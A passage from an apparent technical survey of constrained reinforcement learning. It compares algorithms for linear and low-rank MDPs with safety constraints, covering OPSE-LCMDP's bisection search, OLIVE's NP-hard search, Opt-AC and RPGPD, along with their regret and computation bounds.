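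Capping $\lambda$ at $\sqrt K$ replaces Slater's condition. Optimism guarantees that the chosen policy's estimated score, reward plus $\lambda$ times utility, is at least that of the best permitted policy, up to a small softmax error. If the policy falls short of the threshold by $x$ when $\lambda = \sqrt K$, its estimated reward must be higher by about $x\sqrt K$ to compensate. Rewards cannot differ by more than $H$, so $x$ is at most about $H/\sqrt K$, which adds up to $H\sqrt K$ over the run. Regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, and the agent doesn't need a known safe policy or a margin.

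The search must also avoid overshooting $b$, because each unit of estimated utility above it can reduce reward by $\lambda$, which may be as large as $\sqrt K$. The proof therefore keeps the surplus below about $1/K$, which limits the loss to about $1/\sqrt K$ per episode.

This precision makes the algorithm exponential. Suppose that $\lambda$ rises by $\epsilon$. At the last step, the softmax shifts and the estimated values change by up to about $\sqrt K\,\epsilon$, leaving out factors of $H$ and logarithms. These values are the regression targets for the step before. With up to $K$ changed targets, the regression weights can change by $dK$ times as much, and the softmax at that step contributes another factor of $\sqrt K$. Each of the $H-1$ earlier steps can thus multiply the change by $dK^{3/2}$, and at the first step it may reach $d^{H-1}K^{3H/2-1}\epsilon$. To keep this below $1/K$,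 Ghosh and colleagues set

$$\eta = \frac{1}{d^{H-1}K^{3H/2}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor in the number of actions.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the computation required as $K^H$, which is $10^{40}$ in the example. With the prescribed step size, covering the range from 0 to $\sqrt K$ takes even more, up to $d^{H-1}K^{(3H+1)/2}$ backward passes, or about $5 \times 10^{73}$, in a single episode.

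These figures describe a worst case, and Ghosh and colleagues did not use the theorem's step size in their experiments. For 300,000 episodes of ten steps, they set $\eta = 1/\sqrt{KH}$, about 0.0006, which allows at most about 950,000 passes per episode. Their algorithm had much lower strong violation than either their 2022 algorithm or an earlier primal-dual method, and after 150,000 episodes it selected policies that met the constraint. The other two earned slightly more reward because they kept violating the constraint. The larger step size worked in these problems, but no theorem covers it. They left a faster algorithm with a proof to future work.

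### Planning with pessimistic utilities

Kitamura and colleagues set the stricter goal of meeting the constraint with every policy the agent plays. As in the zero-violation linear programmes for finite CMDPs, the agent knows one policy $\pi^0$ that exceeds the threshold by $\xi$. It also knows the reward and utility functions but not the transition probabilities.

The learner underestimates utility. Let $\hat P_h V$ be the regression estimate of the expected value at the next state, and let $\beta_h(s,a) = \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ measure how unfamiliar a state-action pair is. The pessimistic estimate is

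$$\underline Q_{u,h} = u_h + \mathrm{clip}\big\{\hat P_h \underline V_{u,h+1} - C_u\beta_h,\; 0,\; H-h\big\},$$

where the clip moves any number outside the range $[0, H-h]$ to its nearest end. The optimistic reward estimate $\overline V_r^\pi$ has the same form with a bonus in place of the penalty. A third term, $\overline V_\dagger^\pi$, adds a further exploration bonus, which makes up for the good policies that pessimism rules out. The planning problem is

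$$\max_\pi\; \overline V_r^\pi + \overline V_\dagger^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underline V_u^\pi \ge b .$$

A linear programme over occupancy measures has a variable for every combination of state, action and step. Linear features are useful mainly when there are too many states to list, and the programme is then too large to write down. Fifty on-off sensors, for example, give about $10^{15}$ states. Ghosh et al. (2024) reviewed linear programmes for unconstrained linear MDPs. Some require a finite state space, while others rely on a simulator and a known core set of state-action pairs that represents all the rest.

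The Lagrangian method avoids listing states, but its justification fails when estimates are clipped. Strong duality holds in CMDPs because expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure. Kitamura and colleagues point out that clipped estimates may not be linear in this way, so adjusting a multiplier is not guaranteed to solve the problem.

A small example shows that it can fail. An episode has two steps. Nothing happens at the first, and at the second the agent chooses between "fast", with reward 1 and utility 0, and "slow", with reward 0 and utility 1. Let $p$ be the probability of slow. Suppose the reward estimate is exact, the threshold is 0.3 and the penalty on utility is 0.4, so the clipped utility estimate is $\max(p - 0.4,\, 0)$. The best policy that passes the test has $p = 0.7$ and an expected reward of 0.3.

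Without the clip, the estimate would be $p - 0.4$, and the minimum of the dual function would be 0.3, at $\lambda = 1$. With it, the Lagrangian is

$$1 - p + \lambda\big(\max(p-0.4,\,0) - 0.3\big),$$

which is convex in $p$ and therefore largest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. This gives $d(\lambda) = \max(1 - 0.3\lambda,\; 0.3\lambda)$, whose minimum is 0.5. The best price no longer closes the gap to 0.3. Dynamic programming also goes wrong, since at $\lambda = 1.2$ a backward pass prefers slow at the second step, because $1.2 > 1$. After clipping, however, slow scores only $1.2 \times 0.6 = 0.72$ in total and fast scores 1.

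Removing the clip would restore linearity, but bonuses and penalties would then accumulate over the episode. This accumulation inflated the bound of OptCMDP-bonus, so Kitamura and colleagues regard clipping as essential.

### Bisection over one safety weight

Kitamura and colleagues do not solve the planning problem directly. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, considers only softmax policies with a single adjustable weight $\lambda$ on safety:

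$$\pi_h^\lambda(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\kappa\big(\overline Q_{r,h} + \overline Q_{\dagger,h} + \lambda\,\underline Q_{u,h}\big)(s,a)\Big).$$

The estimates on the right depend on the policy only at later steps, so one backward pass computes both. The number $\kappa$ controls how random the policy is, and the reward estimate includes a small entropy bonus of the same size. In each episode the algorithm does the following:

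1. Test the largest permitted weight, $\lambda = C_\lambda$. If the pessimistic utility is below $b$, play the safe policy $\pi^0$.
2. Otherwise, test $\lambda = 0$. If the pessimistic utility reaches $b$, play that policy.
3. Otherwise, bisect the interval from 0 to $C_\lambda$. Test the midpoint, make it the new upper end if it passes and the new lower end if it fails, and repeat. After $T$ rounds, play the policy at the upper end.

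In the fast-and-slow example with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $C_\lambda = 4$, the search reaches $\lambda \approx 1.009$ after 12 rounds. The resulting policy plays slow with probability 0.707, close to the optimum of 0.7 that the Lagrangian method missed. Raising $\lambda$ from zero in steps the size of the final interval would take about 1,000 tests.

It may seem odd that a weighted sum works here when strong duality fails. The regret proof gets around this by comparing the chosen policy with true values, which nobody has clipped. As in the finite case, a blend of $\pi^0$ and the best permitted policy passes a pessimistic test. The softmax is the best choice in each state for the weighted score plus entropy, and Kitamura and colleagues use this to show that

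$$\overline V_r^{\pi^\lambda} + \overline V_\dagger^{\pi^\lambda} + \lambda\,\underline V_u^{\pi^\lambda}$$

is at least the corresponding score of the blend under the true transitions, up to a small entropy term. The blend's penalised utility is at least $b$, while bisection leaves $\underline V_u^{\pi^\lambda}$ only slightly above $b$. The two $\lambda$ terms therefore almost cancel. What remains says that the chosen policy's optimistic reward is about as high as the true optimum, which is what the exact planner supplied in OptCMDP's proof.

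Estimated utility is still extremely sensitive to $\lambda$, and the bound on its rate of change is again exponential in $H$. But each test halves the interval, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. $T$ is therefore proportional to $H$, up to logarithmic factors, and the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Those logarithmic factors are large. With the theorem's parameters, and with all hidden constants set to 1, the example needs nearly 800 backward passes per episode, although $H$ is only 10. Each pass takes 400 million operations, so planning for a late episode takes about five minutes at a billion operations per second. An implementation that followed the theorem would also need to store $\lambda$ to hundreds of binary digits, compared with 53 for ordinary floating-point numbers. These requirements come from the worst-case proof, and much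 less precision may be enough in practice.

Bisection would apparently also have made the 2024 algorithm efficient. The algorithm's proof needs either a multiplier that leaves the estimated utility just above $b$, or a policy that still fails the test at $\lambda = \sqrt K$. If the test fails at 0 and passes at $\sqrt K$, continuity ensures that bisection finds a suitable multiplier in between. In the example, about 245 halvings would replace the $5 \times 10^{73}$ steps. The exponential number of steps therefore seems to have come from the algorithm's search method, not from the difficulty of the planning problem.

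### The price of never violating the constraint

With high probability, every policy that OPSE-LCMDP plays meets the constraint, because each is either $\pi^0$ or a policy whose pessimistic utility reaches the threshold, and a policy's true utility is at least as high as its pessimistic utility. Kitamura and colleagues mention one earlier algorithm for linear features that avoids all violations, but it applies the limit at every step. That would prevent a drone from using a short burst of high power even if its battery lasted the whole flight.

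The agent must also eventually stop relying on the safe policy. Earlier algorithms for safe linear bandits used the feature vector of a known safe action to guarantee that their planning problem had a solution, but a softmax policy has no such vector. Kitamura and colleagues instead show that the test at $C_\lambda$ passes once the agent is sufficiently certain of the utility of $\pi^0$. Part of their argument is that, with exact values, increasing $\lambda$ never lowers the utility of the softmax policy. Estimated utility can fall as $\lambda$ grows, because a regression can return a negative average for values that are all positive. They therefore bound the estimates above and below by true values.

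The number of episodes spent on $\pi^0$ is at most of order $d^3H^4/\xi^2$, times a logarithm of $K$. In the example this is 80 million, far more than the 10,000 episodes of the run, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that plays only the safe policy throughout. The full regret bound is

$$\tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{d^3K} \;+\; \frac{d^3H^4}{\xi^2} \;+\; \frac{H^4\sqrt{d^5K}}{\xi}\right).$$

The first term comes from exploration and would be present even without a constraint. The second comes from the episodes that run the safe policy, and the third from the extra bonus that offsets pessimism.

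For large $K$, the third term dominates. It exceeds the 2024 bound of Ghosh and colleagues by a factor of $dH^2/\xi$, which is 2,000 in the example. An agent that earns nothing loses at most 10 per episode, which gives a trivial bound. The 2024 bound improves on the trivial bound after about 800,000 episodes, and the OPSE-LCMDP bound does so after about 3.2 trillion.

Part of this increase, a factor of one over the margin $\xi$, is unavoidable when violation must be very low. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) contains a lower bound for problems with a single state and one constraint. It implies that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ must have regret of order $\sqrt K/\xi$ on some problem, whatever planner it uses. The lower bound does not account for the additional factor of $dH^2$. Kitamura and colleagues cite other work that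 suggests a worse dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be inherent, but they leave the question open.

Finite CMDPs are linear CMDPs with one feature per state-action pair ($d = SA$), so OPSE-LCMDP is also the first algorithm for them that keeps every episode safe without solving a linear programme. However, its regret bound in this case grows as $(SA)^{5/2}$, much faster than DOPE's $S\sqrt A$.

### More than one constraint

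Bisection works with one constraint because the weight lies on a line. The policy fails the constraint at the lower end of the interval and passes at the upper end, and each test halves the interval while keeping this true. With two constraints, the weights form a plane. Suppose that one action earns reward, a second supplies the first utility and a third supplies the second utility. Raising the weight on the first utility also takes probability from the third action, so correcting a failure of the first constraint may cause a failure of the second. A failed test therefore no longer determines which half of the plane to discard.

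With exact values, the search could avoid this problem. The dual function is convex in the vector of weights, and the surplus or shortfall in each utility gives its slope, so each test would rule out a half-plane. Clipped estimates do not guarantee that relationship. Kitamura and colleagues describe finding an efficient algorithm for several constraints as an open problem. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their setting extends readily to several constraints, but a step-by-step search over $m$ weights would raise an already exponential number of tests to the power $m$.

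### Strong bounds and changing environments

If every episode meets the constraint, no policy played can earn more than the best permitted one, so the regret of OPSE-LCMDP is also its strong regret. For algorithms that allow violations, regret and strong regret can differ. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) introduces APMPO, an efficient algorithm for linear features with bounds on both strong regret and strong violation. Its rate is nearly optimal when a safety margin exists and sublinear when none is assumed. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) lists an algorithm by Peng and colleagues whose rates fit this description, $\sqrt K$ with a margin and $K^{3/4}$ without one.

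Two other papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the environment stays the same. In an adversarial CMDP, the agent minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, and the loss can change arbitrarily between episodes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, gave the first algorithm with sublinear guarantees for this setting with linear features. The agent sees the whole loss function after acting. Costs come from a fixed distribution, and the agent observes them only for the actions it takes. Regret and weak violation are of order $K^{3/4}$, and the analysis assumes a safety margin.

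The exponent ¾ comes from mixing a little of the uniform policy into the current one, a step that OPDOP also uses. Mixing keeps every action's probability above zero, which the usual proof needs to bound the multiplier. This is harmless in linear kernel CMDPs. In linear CMDPs, however, the exploration bonus must be wide enough to cover every value function that the planner might produce, and mixing enlarges this set. After $n$ mixing steps, the bonus must grow by a factor of about $n$, so mixing in every episode would make the bound useless. Yu, Bae and Lee mix once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes, which makes $n$ about $K^{1/4}$ and multiplies the usual $\sqrt K$ by the same factor, giving $K^{3/4}$. They also shrink the multiplier slightly after each episode to keep it bounded between mixing steps.

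Yu, Wei and Lee later removed the mixing step and recovered the $\sqrt K$ rate. Their algorithm chooses each policy from the accumulated scores of past episodes plus an entropy term that grows with the multipliers. This update has a closed form, and its analysis does not require action probabilities to stay away from zero. A correction to the multiplier update cancels the remaining error. The algorithm also shrinks the features of unfamiliar state-action pairs towards zero instead of clipping value estimates. This technique comes from work on unconstrained adversarial problems, and it keeps estimates bounded and the set of possible policies simple.

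Both losses and constraints may now change arbitrarily, and the agent needs no safety margin. The comparison policy has to meet the constraint in every episode, because no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret and violation against a policy that meets it only on average. A second version of the algorithm counts only positive excess costs when it updates the multiplier, which extends the bound to strong violation. Regret and strong violation are then of order

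$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \sqrt{dH^5K} + d^3H^4 .$$

In the special case of a fixed environment, the leading term matches that of the 2024 result by Ghosh and colleagues when $H \le d^2$, but Yu, Wei and Lee give their basic algorithm a total running time of order $d^3HK + d^2AHK^2$. In the example, this is about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations, or just over an hour at a billion operations per second.

The agent needs more feedback than in the 2024 setting because it must see the full loss and constraint functions after each episode. Yu, Wei and Lee say that, with small changes, their method could handle constraints that are drawn from a fixed distribution and that the agent observes only where it acts. It is still unknown whether an agent can learn efficiently from such limited feedback when the functions change adversarially.

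## General function classes: searching a set of plausible value functions or models

With linear features, one regression per step gives the learner both an estimate and a formula for its uncertainty. Richer classes for describing values or transitions, such as neural networks, usually provide no such formula. Theorists therefore returned to algorithms that keep a confidence set of plausible value functions or models and act on the most favourable one. For many classes this takes few samples, but every round requires a search over the whole set. For OLIVE, an influential early algorithm of this kind, the search is NP-hard even in finite problems. A 2026 algorithm avoids the search in one important unconstrained setting without needing more samples. For problems with a safety limit, the guarantees for general classes still assume optimisation steps that are known to be efficient only in special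 cases.

### Guess, act and discard

Jiang and colleagues published OLIVE in 2017. The learner starts with a class $\mathcal G$ of value functions and a class $\Pi$ of policies, and assumes that they contain the optimal value function and the optimal policy. A candidate is a pair $(g,\pi)$, where $g(x)$ is the total reward that the pair predicts from state $x$ onwards. Each round goes as follows:

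1. Among the pairs that agree with the data, choose the one that predicts the highest total reward.
2. Play its policy for long enough to estimate the actual reward. If this is close to the prediction, return the policy and stop.
3. Otherwise, find a step where the prediction is inconsistent, collect data there with random actions, and discard every pair that disagrees with the new data.

The test for inconsistency is the average Bellman error, which is the average of $g(x_h) - r_h - g(x_{h+1})$ at step $h$ under $\pi$. When these errors are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the predicted reward minus the actual reward. If a pair's predicted reward is 0.5 too high in a ten-step problem, at least one step must have an average error of 0.05 or more, and the test at that step rules out the pair.

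In one two-step problem, the agent moves from the start state $s$ left to $x$ or right to $y$, and then earns 0.2 at $x$ or 0.6 at $y$. Without any data, OLIVE can predict a reward of 1 by setting $g = 1$ everywhere. If it goes left, it earns 0.2 and from then on requires $g(x) = 0.2$. No requirement yet links the value of $s$ to the value of the next state, so the next pair can again predict 1, this time by going right. That adds the requirement $g(y) = 0.6$. The third pair still predicts 1 at $s$, although neither move can earn that much. Its error is at the first step, so OLIVE now requires $g(s)$ to equal the value of the state that $\pi$ chooses. The highest remaining prediction is 0.6, for going right, and it is correct.

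In larger problems the number of rounds could be very large. Jiang and colleagues bounded it for problems with low Bellman rank, where the average error of one candidate on the states that another visits is the inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one for each candidate. If a candidate passes all earlier tests but fails its own, its vector must point in a direction that those tests did not cover. There are only $d$ independent directions at each step, so about $dH$ rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

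Two extensions followed in 2021. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced GOLF, which tests squared errors instead of average errors and has regret of order $\sqrt K$. Du and colleagues defined bilinear classes, which extend the inner-product condition to models as well as value functions. Huang and colleagues note that these frameworks often give sharp sample bounds but that their algorithms are typically intractable.

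### Why the search is not a regression

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, write OLIVE's search as

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{g\in\mathcal G,\;\pi\in\Pi}\;\; & \hat{\mathbb E}_{D_0}[g(x)] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \Big|\hat{\mathbb E}_{D_i}\big[A\,\mathbf 1\{a=\pi(x)\}\,(g(x)-r-g(x'))\big]\Big| \le \varphi \quad\text{for every earlier round } i .
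\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D_0$ contains starting states, $D_i$ contains the data from round $i$, and $\varphi$ allows for sampling error. The data come from random actions, so the indicator keeps only the examples where $\pi$ would have taken the same action. Multiplying by $A$, the number of actions, compensates for the dropped examples.

Regression fits one function to fixed targets. In OLIVE's search, the target $r + g(x')$ changes with $g$, the policy determines which examples are used, and the search maximises predicted value rather than accuracy. If the policy were fixed, the constraints would be linear in $g$, and for a table of values the search would be a linear programme. But with 100 states and 4 actions there are about $10^{60}$ deterministic policies, too many to solve a linear programme for each.

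Dynamic programming avoids this enumeration because Bellman's equation holds in each state separately. OLIVE's constraints are instead averages over many states, so a 0.3 overestimate in one state can cancel a 0.3 underestimate in another, equally likely state. Changing the action in one state can therefore change which actions the constraints permit in other states.

GOLF's constraints have a different complication. For each step, a candidate $f$ must satisfy

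$$\sum \big(f_h(s,a) - y\big)^2 \;\le\; \min_{g}\sum \big(g(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \beta, \qquad y = r + \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

where the sums run over past data. The minimum on the right accounts for noise in the targets, which even the true value function cannot fit. Checking one candidate takes a regression for each step, and the targets of that regression depend on the candidate. The optimistic search then has to maximise over all candidates that pass.

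### A hard search in an easy problem

Dann and colleagues proved that OLIVE's search is NP-hard in finite problems, even when $\varphi = 0$ and the learner knows every expectation exactly. The hard instances arise when OLIVE runs, so the result is stronger than the hardness proof for the linear bandit, which allowed arbitrary ellipsoids and left open whether a learner would ever encounter the hard ones.

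The proof also shows that, unless P = NP, OLIVE cannot carry out its search with polynomially many calls to standard optimisation routines, which theorists often assume the learner can use for rich function classes. Dann and colleagues allow three such routines: linear programming over value functions, least-squares regression, and cost-sensitive classification, which finds the policy with the lowest average cost on a set of examples. All three run in polynomial time in finite problems, so a search that needed only polynomially many calls would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

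The result applies to OLIVE's search, not to the learning problem itself. Efficient algorithms for finite problems have existed for decades, and OptCMDP learns such problems in polynomial time even with a cost limit. Some learning problems are hard for every algorithm, but proving this requires a different kind of argument.

Dann and colleagues attribute part of OLIVE's difficulty to choosing values and policies jointly, and their algorithm, VALOR, separates the two. VALOR handles rich observations, such as camera images, that come from $M$ hidden states with deterministic transitions. It first estimates the values of the next states and stores them as numbers, so choosing the current action becomes a classification problem. To avoid exploring the same hidden state twice, it solves two linear programmes to find the highest and lowest average values that the remaining candidate value functions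 assign to the new observations. If the two values agree, it explores no further from there.

VALOR needs polynomially many calls to these routines and about $M^3H^8A/\varepsilon^5$ episodes, ignoring logarithms of the class sizes. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by 32. The method depends on returning to a hidden state by repeating the same actions, and Dann and colleagues thought it unlikely to work with random transitions. In 2018 they knew of no algorithm that handled that general case efficiently using standard routines.

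### The price of each planner in regressions

A low-rank MDP has transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$, like a linear MDP, but the learner does not know the features $\phi_h$ and has to find them within a class $\Theta$ of candidate models. Huang and colleagues measure the computation a planner needs by how many supervised learning problems it has to solve and how accurately it has to solve each one. The accuracy is specified as a limit on the excess loss, which is the fitted function's expected loss minus the smallest expected loss in its class.

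| Task, to accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Number of regressions | Permitted excess loss in each |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a given policy in one model | 1 | $\varepsilon^2/H$ |
| Find the optimal values in one model | $H$ | $\varepsilon^2 (AC)^{-2H}$ |
| Find the most optimistic values over a confidence set of models | $2^{\tilde O(d^2)}H$ | $\varepsilon^2 (AC)^{-2H}$ |

The coverage constant $C$ is at least 1 and describes how well the distribution of the regression data covers the states that the model can reach from it.

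Evaluating a policy takes little computation because the regression targets are fixed. The learner picks a random step, state and action, simulates the policy in the model to the end of the episode, and uses the total reward as the label. The squared loss is convex, and one regression covers all $H$ steps.

Planning works backwards, and each regression's target is the maximum of the next step's estimates over all actions. The previous regression controls the average error over actions, but the maximum may fall on the action with the largest error, which can be $A$ times the average. Imperfect coverage adds another factor of $C$. The error can therefore grow by a factor of $AC$ at each step, or $(AC)^H$ over the episode, and this factor is squared because the loss is a squared error.

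With 4 actions, 10 steps and the best possible coverage, $C=1$, the permitted loss for planning is smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ by a factor of $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$. (The full formula permits a loss $(AC-1)^2$ times larger, which is 9 times here.) For evaluation the factor is 10. With $C=2$ the factor for planning is about $10^{18}$. The excess loss of a linear regression is typically inversely proportional to the number of samples, so even with $C=1$ this approach could need a trillion times as many simulated transitions for planning as a regression to accuracy $\varepsilon^2$.

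To search a confidence set, Huang and colleagues lay a grid over the models, discard those that fit the data poorly, plan in each remaining model and keep the best result. In the case they analyse, a model has $2d^2$ parameters, so ten grid values per parameter give $10^{18}$ models for $d=3$ and $10^{200}$ for $d=10$.

These are the best known upper bounds on the computation required. Huang and colleagues prove no lower bounds and leave open whether methods that need less computation exist. They also cite the NP-hardness of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another, but the hardness of the general problem does not show that this particular search is hard.

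### Optimism without the search

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, Opt-AC, is an actor-critic method, meaning that it alternates between estimating the values of a policy (the critic) and improving the policy (the actor). Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Fit one model to the data by maximum likelihood.
2. Add a bonus to the reward wherever the fitted features point in a direction with little data.
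3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, estimate the value of every action under the policy already chosen for later steps, limit the estimates to their possible range, and choose the best action.
4. Collect $H-1$ new episodes with this policy, choosing random actions at two consecutive steps of each.

Opt-AC replaces the search over models with a bonus, as OptCMDP-bonus does for finite problems. Unlike OptCMDP-bonus, Opt-AC has a backward pass in which it can limit inflated values.

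Huang and colleagues describe Opt-AC as relying only on policy evaluation, but the backward pass also amounts to planning in one model. It takes much less computation than the method in the table because it evaluates an already fixed policy on states which that policy reaches in simulation. Errors from later steps then add up instead of multiplying. With 4 actions, 10 steps and $C=1$, an iteration takes at most 45 regressions besides the model fit, with a permitted loss of about $\varepsilon^2/2{,}600{,}000$. The policy need not be optimal in the fitted model. It only has to do almost as well there as the policy that is optimal in the real environment, and the regret proof for OptCMDP requires only the same of its planner.

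Opt-AC finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5d^3A^2\log|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. The best earlier bound in the comparison by Huang and colleagues has $d^4$ in place of $d^3$, and its algorithm, RAFFLE, needs a planner for one model. Two algorithms that plan over a confidence set have bounds with $d^9$ and $d^{11}$, although they assume only a class of features and not a class of full models. Dropping the expensive planner therefore cost no samples in this setting. The gain of a factor of $d$ comes from a sharper proof that permits a smaller bonus, so it does not show that cheaper planning saves samples.

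The computationally demanding search may still have a statistical advantage. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Tan, Fan and Wei that plans over a confidence set and has a bound linear in its dimension. That dimension is a different measure of complexity, so the bound isn't directly comparable to Opt-AC's. The known lower bound for low-rank MDPs, $HdA/\varepsilon^2$, leaves room for improvement. With $H = d = 10$ and 4 actions, Opt-AC's bound is 4 million times larger, even without the logarithm.

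The computational guarantee also depends heavily on coverage. Opt-AC needs a sampling distribution that covers every state the optimal policy would visit in the fitted models, and Huang and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution when the state space is bounded. Suppose a state has 20 coordinates and the optimal policy keeps each one within a tenth of its range. Then the coverage coefficient $C$ is at least $10^{20}$, and the permitted regression loss shrinks by a factor of at least $10^{40}$. A larger $C$ requires more accurate regressions but no more real episodes.

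Huang and colleagues tested a practical variant on six standard control tasks, with four random seeds each. The variant replaced the backward pass with the policy update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a common deep learning method, so the experiments do not test the algorithm in the theorem. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the variant scored 6,152 without the exploration bonus and 6,454 with it, compared with 4,994 for plain SAC. Huang and colleagues write that the bonus also improved performance on the four-legged Ant, but they report a score of 2,701 without the bonus and 1,910 with it, compared with 2,081 for SAC.

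Opt-AC has no safety constraint, and adding one would not be straightforward. Its backward pass picks one best action in each state, but a constrained problem may require choosing among actions at random. A Lagrange multiplier would make the problem unconstrained, but limiting values to their possible range can break strong duality, as it does for Kitamura and colleagues' pessimistic estimates.

### A safety limit and a fitted actor

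For constrained problems, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (September 2026) also replaces the planner with policy evaluation. Its algorithm, RPGPD, uses the damped primal-dual updates that Müller and colleagues developed for finite problems, but it uses regression to form optimistic estimates of the current policy's values instead of computing them from a table of transition estimates.

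With many states, the policy becomes hard to store. The exact update multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q)$, so after 1,000 updates the policy depends on 1,000 value functions. RPGPD therefore approximates each new policy with a softmax of a linear function that has a fixed number of parameters. It fits the parameters by least squares to differences in value between actions, which are enough because a softmax doesn't change when every action's score rises by the same amount. The fit uses a small set of states and pairs of actions, chosen so that the error on this set bounds the error everywhere. The paper shows that such a set exists but assumes the set is already available, for linear CMDPs as well as for general classes.

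This approximation has an error $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$, which measures how much progress towards the optimum an update loses, relative to the step size. As in Müller and colleagues' analysis, each update multiplies the distance to the damped optimum by $1-\eta\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the damping, but now the actor's error adds up to $\eta H\epsilon_{\text{act}}$. The distance can therefore settle at about $H\epsilon_{\text{act}}/\tau$. Stronger damping lowers this level but moves the damped optimum further from the true one. With the best compromise, the lost reward and the violation of the final policy are both at most

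$$\tilde O\!\left(\varepsilon + \frac{H^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\,\epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the safety margin. More episodes reduce $\varepsilon$ but not the second term. With 10 steps and a margin of 1, the actor's error has to be as small as $10^{-5}$ before this term falls to 1, ignoring constants, and it must fall by another factor of eight to halve the term. In OptCMDP's analysis, by contrast, a planning error contributes only its own size to the average loss.

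If the actor is exact and the learner reuses all past data, the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many episodes. For finite problems, this rate improves on the $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ that Müller and colleagues' analysis implies. But the other factors in the bound are large, and it is about $8\times10^{19}$ episodes even at a tolerance close to 1 for a linear CMDP with 20 features for the values, 20 for the actor, 10 steps, one constraint and a margin of 1.

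The paper claims computational efficiency only for linear CMDPs. It also proves last-iterate guarantees for general classes, but there the evaluation oracle assumes much more:

- The class must contain the expected reward plus next-state value, $r + PV$, for every bounded function $V$. OLIVE needs only the optimal value function and the optimal policy to be in its classes.
- The learner must find exact least-squares fits, although the proof could allow for a small error.
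- The exploration bonus at a state-action pair is the largest disagreement between any two functions that fit the data. To keep the number of possible bonuses small, the learner also has to compute a similar maximum for every past observation and round the data to a fixed grid.

Computing the bonus again requires searching a confidence set, but this search is easier than OLIVE's because the state and action are fixed and no policy is involved. The bonus has the familiar closed form for linear functions, and computing it is a convex problem for any convex class, but neural networks do not form a convex class in general. The sample bound also depends on the eluder dimension, which limits how often new observations can differ greatly from what the learner predicted. Dann and colleagues noted in 2018 that this dimension was known to be small only for some simple classes.

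The experiment used a small synthetic linear CMDP and did not test the oracle for general function classes. Over 15,000 policy updates, the damped method stabilized while the undamped one kept oscillating.

### Exploring before the constraint matters

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates exploration from the constraint. The method first runs a reward-free algorithm, which explores without using rewards or costs and learns enough to plan for any reward function later. The constrained problem then becomes a series of unconstrained ones.

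Suppose each policy has a vector of expected totals, such as reward and cost, and the agent wants this vector to lie in a convex target set. In each round, the method chooses a direction $\theta$ that points from the target set towards the current results. It plans for the single reward $-\theta^\top \mathbf r$, where $\mathbf r$ is the vector of rewards and costs, and plays the resulting policy for one episode. It then adjusts $\theta$ by a gradient step. At the end, it outputs a mixture that picks one of the policies at random. To maximise reward under a cost limit, the agent adds a minimum reward to the target set and uses binary search to find the highest achievable minimum.

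In the example with "fast" and "slow", a mixture that plays fast with probability $p$ has expected reward $p$ and expected cost $p$. If the target is a reward of at least 0.6 and a cost of at most 0.5, the closest mixture has $p = 0.55$ and misses the target by about 0.07, so the binary search lowers the required reward. With a required reward of 0.5, the mixture with $p = 0.5$ meets the target.

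For every direction $\theta$, the planner in this method only has to return a policy within a given tolerance of the best one for the reward weighted by $\theta$, so it never handles a cost limit. Efficient backward passes can do this in finite problems and linear MDPs. The standard analysis of gradient steps gives a number of planner calls of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for each target set, or about 10,000 with $H = 10$ steps and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

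For linear MDPs, Miryoosefi and Jin's algorithm needs $\tilde O(d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. With 20 features, 10 steps and a tolerance of 1, that is 8 billion, far below RPGPD's bound. But the guarantee is for a mixture of policies, and an individual policy in it may break the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover exploration, when the agent ignores the limit and could exceed it in every episode. If an agent explores for $m$ of its $K$ episodes and then uses the result, its total loss is of order $m + K/\sqrt m$. The best choice of $m$ gives $K^{2/3}$, which is worse than the $\sqrt K$ of algorithms that learn and exploit at the same time.

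The reduction may also work for constrained learning in low-rank MDPs. Huang and colleagues list two reward-free algorithms for that setting, FLAMBE and RAFFLE, both of which need a planner for a single model. Combining either algorithm with the reduction should handle a cost limit without searching a confidence set, if the planner can return a good policy for every weighted reward.

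## Hardness proofs for learning with linear value functions

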